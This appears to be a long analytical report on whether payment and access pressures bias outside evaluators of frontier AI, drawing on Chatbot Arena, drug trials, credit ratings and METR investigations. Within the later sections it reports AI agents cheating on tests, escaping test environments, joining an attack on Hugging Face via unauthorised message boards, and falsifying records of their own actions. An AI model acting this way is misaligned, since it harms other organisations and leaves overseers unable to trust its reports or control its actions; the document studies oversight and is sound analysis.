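The nearest evidence from AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

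The researchers found that some developers were privately testing many unreleased variants of a model and could then choose which one to release. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories, and inferred that only some developers knew they could submit several.

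Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than rival models did.

The researchers also tested how much luck affects a rating by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer that could discard the lower score would have gained several places, in the first case without improving its model.

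### How the best of many scores raises a ranking

Suppose a developer's model has a true rating of 1,200 and a rival's has one of 1,210. Luck in the votes gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points, slightly less than the error margins on Cohere's identical copies imply. The rival submits one model. The developer tests *n* equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. On average, that score is 1,200 + 10 × *e*ₙ, where *e*ₙ is the expected largest value among *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27.

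| Variants tested | Average published score | Chance of ranking above the better rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 24% |
| 3 | 1,208 | 45% |
| 10 | 1,215 | 68% |
| 27 | 1,220 | 81% |

With 27 attempts, the worse model would score higher about four times in five, even though every vote was genuine and nobody altered a score.

The example assumes that the variants are equally good and that the lucky private score is the one published. In practice, variants differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest scorer is partly picking a better model. That part of the gain is real, but it still favours a developer that gets more attempts than its rivals.

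### The platform's reply and its later rules

Arena, as the platform is now called, replied that any advantage from luck soon shrinks because it keeps collecting votes. Suppose the ten-variant winner in the example earned its score from 1,000 private votes and then received 3,000 new ones. The private votes would make up a quarter of the total, so the 15-point advantage would shrink to about four points. Arena estimated the advantage at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

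Arena mostly has the better argument about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper, but at about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that both the gain and the assumed spread came from a simulation and had little to do with its actual ratings. But even a gain of 11 points could change the order of closely matched models, since the four models between Cohere's identical copies fell within 17 points.

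Arena also noted that the error margins of those two copies overlapped, so their difference was within normal statistical noise. This is true, but such noise is why picking the best of several scores gives a higher result. In its first response, Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that developers released. This disappointed Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, who thought it missed the point of the paper.

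Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But some of the Cohere models were part of the researchers' experiment, and Cohere had submitted none before that experiment.

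Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. The September 2025 version of its policy (LMArena, 2025) added a public log of changes to the method. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies the provisional mark to any model that was tested anonymously before release. Arena now also lists the models it has retired.

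Developers may still test several variants, and Arena gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Without those changes, readers can't tell how many attempts came before a published score.

Developers also differed in how much data they got. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. Google and OpenAI together received an estimated 40% of the data. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and adjusts the ratings for this. But the data could help a developer train for the leaderboard. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark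 rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this benchmark uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the gain might not carry over to live voting.

The study therefore shows unequal treatment of developers, some of it deliberate policy, but it does not show that anyone bought a result. Ordinary users cast the votes, and the researchers did not trace any payments to the platform. The same statistical problem could affect paid evaluation, because a developer that hired several evaluators and cited only the most favourable report would benefit even if each evaluator was impartial.

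### Sponsored drug and device studies

Medicine offers much more evidence on payment. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare their funding and that trials in the same field often have similar designs. Researchers can therefore sort the trials by funder and compare outcomes.

Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

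The gap in overall conclusions was slightly larger, with sponsored studies reaching favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies (interval 1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The campaign group TranspariMED (2017) reported that sponsored studies also showed fewer harms, but Cochrane had only four papers on this, and their results were too uncertain to support the claim.

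Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients to treatments at random, and the sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. Checking the studies against a list of good methods would therefore not have revealed what made the sponsored ones more favourable.

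The main confounder is the choice of what to study. A manufacturer may drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of those it expects to work. Its trials would then succeed more often without any bias. It may also compare its drug with a poor alternative, so that even a well-run trial favors the drug. Dropping weak drugs is harmless, but a poor comparison can mislead doctors, and the ratio of 1.27 could reflect either or both. According to TranspariMED's account of the review, the ways a sponsor can influence outcomes include how questions are framed and selective reporting.

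Another of Cochrane's findings is harder to explain by the choice of drug. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the study's own results 0.83 times as often as in other studies. If the two agreed in 90% of independent studies, they would agree in about 75% of sponsored ones. This estimate comes from six papers, but it matters for AI evaluation because much of an evaluator's influence comes from deciding what a score means.

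More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Doctors may be more likely to cite trials of successful treatments, which would raise both figures. The comparison also leaves out trials with no industry funding.

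The same data provide little evidence that outside analysts solve the problem. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.7% of trials analysed only by industry staff and 87.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Outside analysts have limited influence if the sponsor has already chosen the question and the design.

### Credit ratings that issuers pay for

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The borrower, called the issuer, now usually pays for the rating, but investors used to pay. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to study whether ratings depend on who pays for them.

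One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

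Both agencies rated the same bonds, so changes in the economy or in bond quality can't easily explain the result. S&P's ratings also rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, for example where the issuer probably paid a higher fee. This is strong evidence that the switch caused the increase.

It is weaker evidence that the new ratings were wrong, because issuers may also give more private information to an agency they pay. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same changes at Moody's and S&P and found that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. The agencies that charged issuers also became relatively better at predicting default. On this reading, payment made ratings more generous because the agencies had learned good news that investors lacked. An AI developer might likewise show a paid evaluator more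 of its internal safeguards, which could make the report both more favorable and more accurate.

The S&P study concerns the effect of payment in general, but an evaluator may worry more about losing a particular client. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, examined this for ratings of securities that banks create by bundling mortgages and other loans. For each of the 672 deals in their main sample, which covered 1999 to 2011, they measured how much other business of this kind the issuer had given the rating agency during the surrounding 12 months.

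They then compared the ratings each issuer received from agencies that got different amounts of its business. This controls for differences between issuers, such as one bank being better managed than another. They also adjusted for insurance, late payments on the underlying loans and other signs of risk.

Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Efing and Hau measured ratings by the extra interest that investors would demand for bonds with those ratings. They calculated that an increase of one standard deviation in business, equivalent to about four times as much, reduced that extra interest by 41%, or about 0.04 percentage points on an average deal. Converting their logarithmic estimate exactly gives a reduction of about a third, which is still large.

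Moody's gave its top rating to about 67% of the value of an average deal, but to about 74% for deals from the largest tenth of its clients, even though borrowers in those clients' deals fell behind on their payments more often. This favouritism was greater for complicated deals and during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006.

Favourable ratings could also attract business. If an agency's method happened to suit one bank's deals, the bank might keep returning to it, and the data would show the same pattern even if the agency never changed its judgement to please anyone. Efing and Hau's adjustments for risk don't rule this out. A bank's choice of a lenient agency is also a problem for investors, but forbidding agencies to do favours would not solve it.

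*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found direct signs of such selection in corporate bonds. Issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default later, but investors seemed to expect this and demanded higher interest. Readers of an AI system card would find it harder to adjust similarly if they didn't know which other evaluators the developer had consulted.

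### How far the comparisons carry over

Credit ratings are the closer comparison for a paid AI evaluator. Rating agencies and evaluators both sell judgements about someone else's product, often to the same few clients, and have a lot of freedom in how they reach those judgements. Efing and Hau found that rating agencies favoured clients more when deals were harder to assess, and a frontier model is probably harder to assess than a bundle of mortgages.

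AI evaluators and rating agencies are paid on different terms, however. Efing and Hau quote the US Securities and Exchange Commission as saying that an agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating. An issuer that disliked a proposed rating could therefore decline it and avoid most of the cost. OpenAI promises to pay evaluators whatever the results, and Apollo refuses any other arrangement, so the current fee should put less pressure on evaluators than it put on rating agencies, although the hope of future work is still a source of pressure.

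Cochrane's category of sponsored studies includes those that manufacturers carried out themselves, which are more like a developer's own tests than outside evaluations. The ratio of 1.27 may therefore overstate the effect of paying an outsider. But drug trials follow detailed protocols, and regulators can examine the data before approving a product. AI evaluators have fewer common standards, which leaves more room for judgement and makes bias harder for others to notice.

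Legal liability may also restrain rating agencies more than evaluators. The US Justice Department sued S&P for letting commercial relationships inflate its ratings before the financial crisis. AI evaluation has no comparable history of enforcement, so evaluators have less reason to fear that a lenient report will lead to a lawsuit.

The AI market is also much smaller, with only a handful of frontier developers compared with 949 issuers in Efing and Hau's wider dataset. Payment could therefore have a larger effect on an evaluator that depends on fees, though probably a smaller one on an organisation with large donations, such as Epoch.

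Investors eventually learn whether a bond defaults, and doctors can check a drug against later trials. But a dangerous AI ability that an evaluator missed may never cause a visible accident, so a lenient evaluator could keep its reputation for longer. It is also less clear which findings a developer would want to pay for, since, as Leicht argued, alarming results can be good publicity. If payment made reports more dramatic about a model's abilities but milder about its safeguards, a study that measured only how alarming the reports were overall could miss both effects.

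These differences make it unwise to apply the size of the effect in either field to AI evaluators. The direction is more informative, since sponsors in both fields got more favourable judgements, probably in part because of bias. The evidence is stronger that payment affects what gets tested, published and concluded than that it leads to falsified measurements. None of these studies assigned payment at random, unlike an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which did so along with other reforms.

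## Whether the need for continued access changes what evaluators say

Only the developer can invite an evaluator to study its next unreleased model, so even an evaluator that charges nothing can lose access by criticising the developer. Efing and Hau found that credit rating agencies favoured issuers that brought them repeat business. Nobody appears to have measured whether the hope of repeat access affects AI evaluators in the same way. The evidence consists of evaluators' own admissions, a few published sets of terms, and what developers did after critical reports.

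### What one harsh report could cost

The earlier calculation of what an evaluator loses by writing an unwelcome report treated all future work as a single sum. An evaluator that hopes to return for every new model faces the same choice each time, so it helps to count each engagement separately. Let *V* now be the value of one engagement. As before, *p* is the chance of another engagement after a mild report, and *q* is the chance after a harsh one. Let *d* be the weight the evaluator gives to an engagement one round away compared with one today.

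An evaluator that always writes mild reports has a relationship worth *W*. This equals the current engagement plus the discounted chance of being in the same position next time, so *W* = *V* + *dpW*, which gives *W* = *V*/(1 − *dp*). After one harsh report, the evaluator can expect future value of *dqW* instead of *dpW*. The harsh report therefore costs it

*d*(*p* − *q*)*V* / (1 − *dp*).

If *V* is 1, *d* is 0.9, *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.6, the relationship is worth about 6.9 engagements. A mild report preserves about 5.9 engagements' worth of future value, and a harsh one preserves about 3.7, or 2.2 fewer. These numbers are invented, but varying them shows which features of the relationship matter most.

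| Situation | *d* | *p* | *q* | Cost of one harsh report, in engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Developer reacts only slightly | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Developer doesn't react | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Relationship is insecure anyway | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Evaluator cares less about the future | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The *V* in the formula need not include money. For METR, which doesn't charge developers, *V* could be the chance to study a model months before the public sees it, and the research and influence that result.

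A report does the evaluator no harm when *q* equals *p*, however valuable the access is. An evaluator sure of its next invitation could want it badly and still have no reason to soften a report. In the example of the insecure relationship, the developer's reaction lowers the chance of a next engagement by 35 percentage points, as in the original example, but the report does less than a third as much harm because the evaluator had less to lose. Regular access may therefore increase the pressure on evaluators unless developers also stop reacting to what evaluators write.

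Early evaluators had little regular access to protect. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it did not yet have formal arrangements and access commitments from developers. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the same period, found only one recent public case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Security Institute what the post described as minimal access.

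The formula also assumes that a developer never invites an evaluator back after dropping it. If a dropped evaluator instead had a 50% chance of returning in each later round, the loss in the original example would fall from 2.2 engagements to about 0.5. A harsh report may also bring benefits, such as donations or credibility with legislators, and for an evaluator known for frankness these could outweigh the lost engagements.

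### METR's admission and the silent exit

METR has said that its relationships with developers affected its work. The statement appears in a footnote to the executive summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally.

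Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report about the industry.

Companies could withdraw at any point before approving any of their non-public information for the public report, and METR would not tell anyone they had taken part. METR called this the option to "exit silently". A company could read METR's private report about it and then withdraw. METR has not said that any company withdrew this way.

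If companies leave silently, those that remain could look safer than the whole group. Suppose one company in five has a serious weakness, and half of those companies leave after METR finds it. Only one in nine of the remaining companies would have the weakness. Every statement about them could be accurate, but a reader who generalised to the industry would underestimate the share of companies with a serious weakness by almost half.

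The option to leave could also influence reports on the companies that stayed. Until a company approved its information, it could respond to a dispute over wording by leaving, and METR would lose all of that company's evidence. Giving up one sentence to keep the rest might seem reasonable. METR has not described any such bargain, and some or all of the companies may have joined the pilot only because they could leave without embarrassment.

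The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. It called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which some companies had to review and approve its reports.

Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. It did not mark where it had left out several interesting details that supported its main claims. Readers know these details existed but can't judge whether they would have made the claims more persuasive.

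METR says its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. The silent exit was one result. METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

A careful researcher would often leave out a claim like that for reasons unrelated to access. It matters more whether METR treated weak flattering claims the same way. If it kept those and dropped the unflattering ones, the report would favour the companies even though METR could defend every sentence in it. METR hasn't published the omitted claims, so readers can't check.

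METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This probably made participating less risky for the companies, since none had to fear coming last. But it also meant withholding comparisons that customers and legislators would want to see. If one company monitored its agents much less closely than the others, a report about the industry in general would put little pressure on that company to improve.

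METR stands by its conclusions. It judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust, but expected that to change substantially within months. No company would want its internal safeguards described this way, so the need for good relations did not stop METR from publishing a worrying conclusion.

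The admission is strong evidence that the need for access affects evaluators' decisions, because METR had no obvious reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because METR might have disclosed nearly every compromise, or its staff might have made others without recognising them. An evaluator that has published no such admission may have compromised more often than METR, so the lack of an admission is not a reason to trust that evaluator more.

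One reader replied to METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That argument was more convincing in May than after September, when six companies had publicly promised to work with outside evaluators, because a company that has made such a promise also loses something if a respected evaluator stops working with it.

### Critical findings that a developer had to approve

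A month after the pilot report, METR was again working under the older kind of terms. For its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed these terms in a note on independence at the top of the post.

The post nonetheless reported that METR had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. Cheating here meant exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods to get a better score. METR added that the instructions in a test can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate partly reflects the test conditions.

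OpenAI's approval shows that a developer with a veto will sometimes allow embarrassing findings to be published. But the public saw only the approved version, so it can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes or METR wrote the draft with OpenAI's lawyers in mind. OpenAI may also have had little to gain from blocking the result, since users could discover the cheating themselves once they had the model.

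METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic had a more obvious gap. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

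That disclosure was blunter than the one in May, when METR said companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond any exceptions noted in the report. It helps readers judge how far to trust the study, though they still can't examine the missing evidence. The headline finding is also a poor test of whether METR is willing to displease Anthropic, because an alarming result can serve as publicity for a developer's technology, as Leicht argued about evaluations in general.

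### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a better test because it concerned a real failure that harmed another company. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in total. They described the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August.

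On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the facts of the attack:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to hide their actions
- whether they worked together.

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misconduct. The question was reasonable, since many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and the investigators found that this led agents to look for ways to cheat. It also gave OpenAI a chance at an answer that put part of the blame on the test.

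The agreement did not let the investigators examine anything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. METR had earlier published a list of possible questions for such an investigation, and three of its topics were missing from the agreement: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

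OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI itself says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Both facts were outside the investigation's scope.

Most of the permitted questions were about what the agents did, and most of the excluded ones were about how OpenAI had trained, contained and investigated them. The investigators could therefore answer every permitted question frankly, and criticize the agents harshly, while leaving the most embarrassing decisions by OpenAI's managers unexamined. Wildeford's criticism that the terms were incompatible with a genuinely independent investigation applies most strongly to these exclusions.

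The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits to analyse the evidence. Access to OpenAI's internal records was worth more to this investigation than the credits, because METR could probably have paid for the credits from its donations but could not have bought the records.

The investigators still lacked some kinds of access. They couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data and rely on OpenAI to collect it.

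They also relied on an OpenAI product, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the evidence, because many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledged they could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis. They did not notice it lying, but they doubted they would have caught it every time. They checked some of its work by hand and found errors, some of which they had missed for a while.

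OpenAI was generous in other ways. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data behind earlier drafts. The number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300, and nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth. The investigators say they understood the incident substantially better after each return visit, so letting OpenAI see early drafts probably made the final report more accurate.

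OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators marked one redaction in the text, where OpenAI, citing intellectual property, had removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. At the top of the report, they stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

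OpenAI also commented on matters beyond confidential information. The investigators say that in response they made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". That description could cover replacing an unfair word with an accurate one, but also moving a damaging finding from the first page to the tenth. Readers can't tell how many edits were of each kind without seeing the earlier drafts.

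The published findings were still damaging to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions, but took part anyway.

They also found that at least a fifth of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsification, although all the examples the investigators found were small tests. This finding was especially awkward for OpenAI because developers rely on such records to detect misconduct.

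An evaluator willing to write whatever OpenAI wanted would hardly have published these findings. Their publication is strong evidence against the idea that dependence on access makes evaluators suppress serious facts. It is weaker evidence against milder effects on wording or on what evaluators choose to examine, since the investigators accepted OpenAI's limits before they began.

Redwood's involvement may also have made it easier to be frank. In the formula, Redwood's *V* is probably smaller than METR's because, as Buck said, Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers. If METR had wanted to soften a finding to protect future access, it would have had to persuade Redwood, which had less to lose.

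### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also need cooperation from a developer's staff, who can tell them which records exist and what they mean. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and two of them said the company had objected to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. According to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job".

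Korbak said OpenAI gave his contact with METR as the reason for firing him. He inferred that the company had actually fired him because he had been warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Mikita Balesni, who had helped investigate the attack, said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites the researchers' joint letter, which says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored.

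The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had fired her for a different reason: accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards. Her account complicates the claim that OpenAI dismissed people for talking to evaluators, although she also warned colleagues that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

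OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

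This last statement suggests that contact with an evaluator was part of OpenAI's complaint. The Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also suggests this. It cited people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had parted ways with the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation.

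Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have told METR something OpenAI considered confidential while believing his role allowed it. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who repeatedly breaks its rules on confidential information, whoever receives it. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the policies, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a serious leak or a disagreement about what an evaluator needed to know.

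This uncertainty matters for evaluators even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. An employee who doesn't know where the limit lies will probably stay well inside it. Suppose an evaluator asks whether a monitoring system recorded an event. A confident employee might answer yes and add that the system missed ten similar events the week before, while a nervous one might only answer yes. The evaluator would learn much less from the nervous employee, despite having the same formal access.

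An evaluator might also leave out a finding to protect the person who supplied it. If an investigation relied on only a few people, a specific detail could reveal its source to the developer. Omitting it would be considerate, but the public would lose the same information as if the evaluator had omitted it to please the developer.

KJZZ reports that METR declined to comment on the dismissals. METR may have known little about them or had legal duties of confidentiality, and a comment might have hurt Korbak's position. METR also needed OpenAI's cooperation for future work. The day after Korbak's post, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it later chose METR as one of four organisations. METR's refusal to comment is therefore consistent with protecting its access, but also with having nothing useful to add.

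Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not do so in the following weeks, and Mowshowitz dates its new agreement with METR to 16 November.

### Whether developers have withdrawn access after criticism

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer ended an evaluator's access because of a harsh report. In the closest case, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to give the UK's AI Security Institute its restricted model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations got access. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing.

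The institute had recently published a post about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the earlier Mythos 5. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic was reacting to the post, though the timing might suggest retaliation. Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro published its article. Anthropic had itself already admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, so the post was not the first bad news on the subject.

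American policy is a plausible alternative explanation. In June, the US had temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, and British officials saw the September refusal as part of a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the institute would reportedly not get new models from OpenAI either, although OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier. Since the change affected two competing developers at about the same time, a common cause is more likely than one company's annoyance at a blog post.

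The refusal still matters for independence because it shows how easily even a government-funded evaluator can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. An evaluator that sees this may become more careful about what it can control, including the tone of its reports.

Developers can also give an evaluator less time without refusing access. In one documented case, OpenAI shortened SecureBio's test of Astra by a day, but SecureBio has published no evidence that earlier findings were the reason. A tight release schedule could easily explain the cut.

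Short tests are in any case common. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected dates from system cards and evaluators' reports:

| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About one week for most of the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Access began seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
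| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Eight days |

According to OpenAI's entry in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous period it gave any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, which is shorter than the 20 business days mentioned in AEF-1. Developers gave short periods to several evaluators with different sources of income, so general haste explains the pattern better than punishment.

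But when short access periods are normal, one meant as punishment would be hard to notice. Suppose a developer always invites an evaluator back with the same probability, so *p* and *q* are both 0.95, but gives it half as much useful access the next time if its report was harsh. With *d* at 0.9, the expected loss from a harsh report is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.4 of an engagement. The record of invitations would look normal, and the developer could blame the shorter access on the launch date.

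The best evidence against retaliation is that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working with METR after it criticised them. OpenAI engaged METR again less than three months after the Hugging Face report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

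Two renewals can't establish that evaluators can criticize developers without risking their access. Suppose it is equally likely that developers invite critical evaluators back 95% of the time or 60% of the time. If the two developers decided independently, seeing both renew raises the probability of the more tolerant policy from 50% to about 71%. The renewals are some evidence of tolerance, but even if each developer turned away 40% of critical evaluators, both would renew more than a third of the time.

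The decisions also came soon after both companies had publicly promised, in September, to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive had named METR as an example, so dropping it would have looked like a broken promise. A less famous evaluator, or METR itself in a year with less public attention, might be less likely to be invited back after a harsh report.

Refusals are also harder to observe than renewals. A developer announces its agreements with evaluators but has no reason to announce that it considered one evaluator and chose another. An evaluator that hopes to be invited later has little reason to complain. Researchers could partly fill this gap by asking evaluators to disclose confidentially each request for access, the developer's response, and the tone of their previous report. Because the field has only a few dozen organisations, collecting enough cases to estimate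 *p* and *q* with any confidence would take several years.

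## Who controls scope and publication

A developer has no need to retaliate over a finding it dislikes if it can keep the finding out of the report. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. The contracts let OpenAI keep findings out of reports on much of the evaluators' work.

### The clauses OpenAI published in 2025

One excerpt lets evaluators use their results for noncommercial research and academic publication. They can't disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI must approve the work in writing before publication. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds, so evaluators have to trust OpenAI not to withhold approval for other reasons.

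The contract defines confidential information broadly, to include OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using them. If an evaluator designed its own test and ran it on an unreleased model, the score could be OpenAI's confidential information. The contract's terms are also confidential, so the evaluator couldn't quote the relevant clause to explain a gap in its report.

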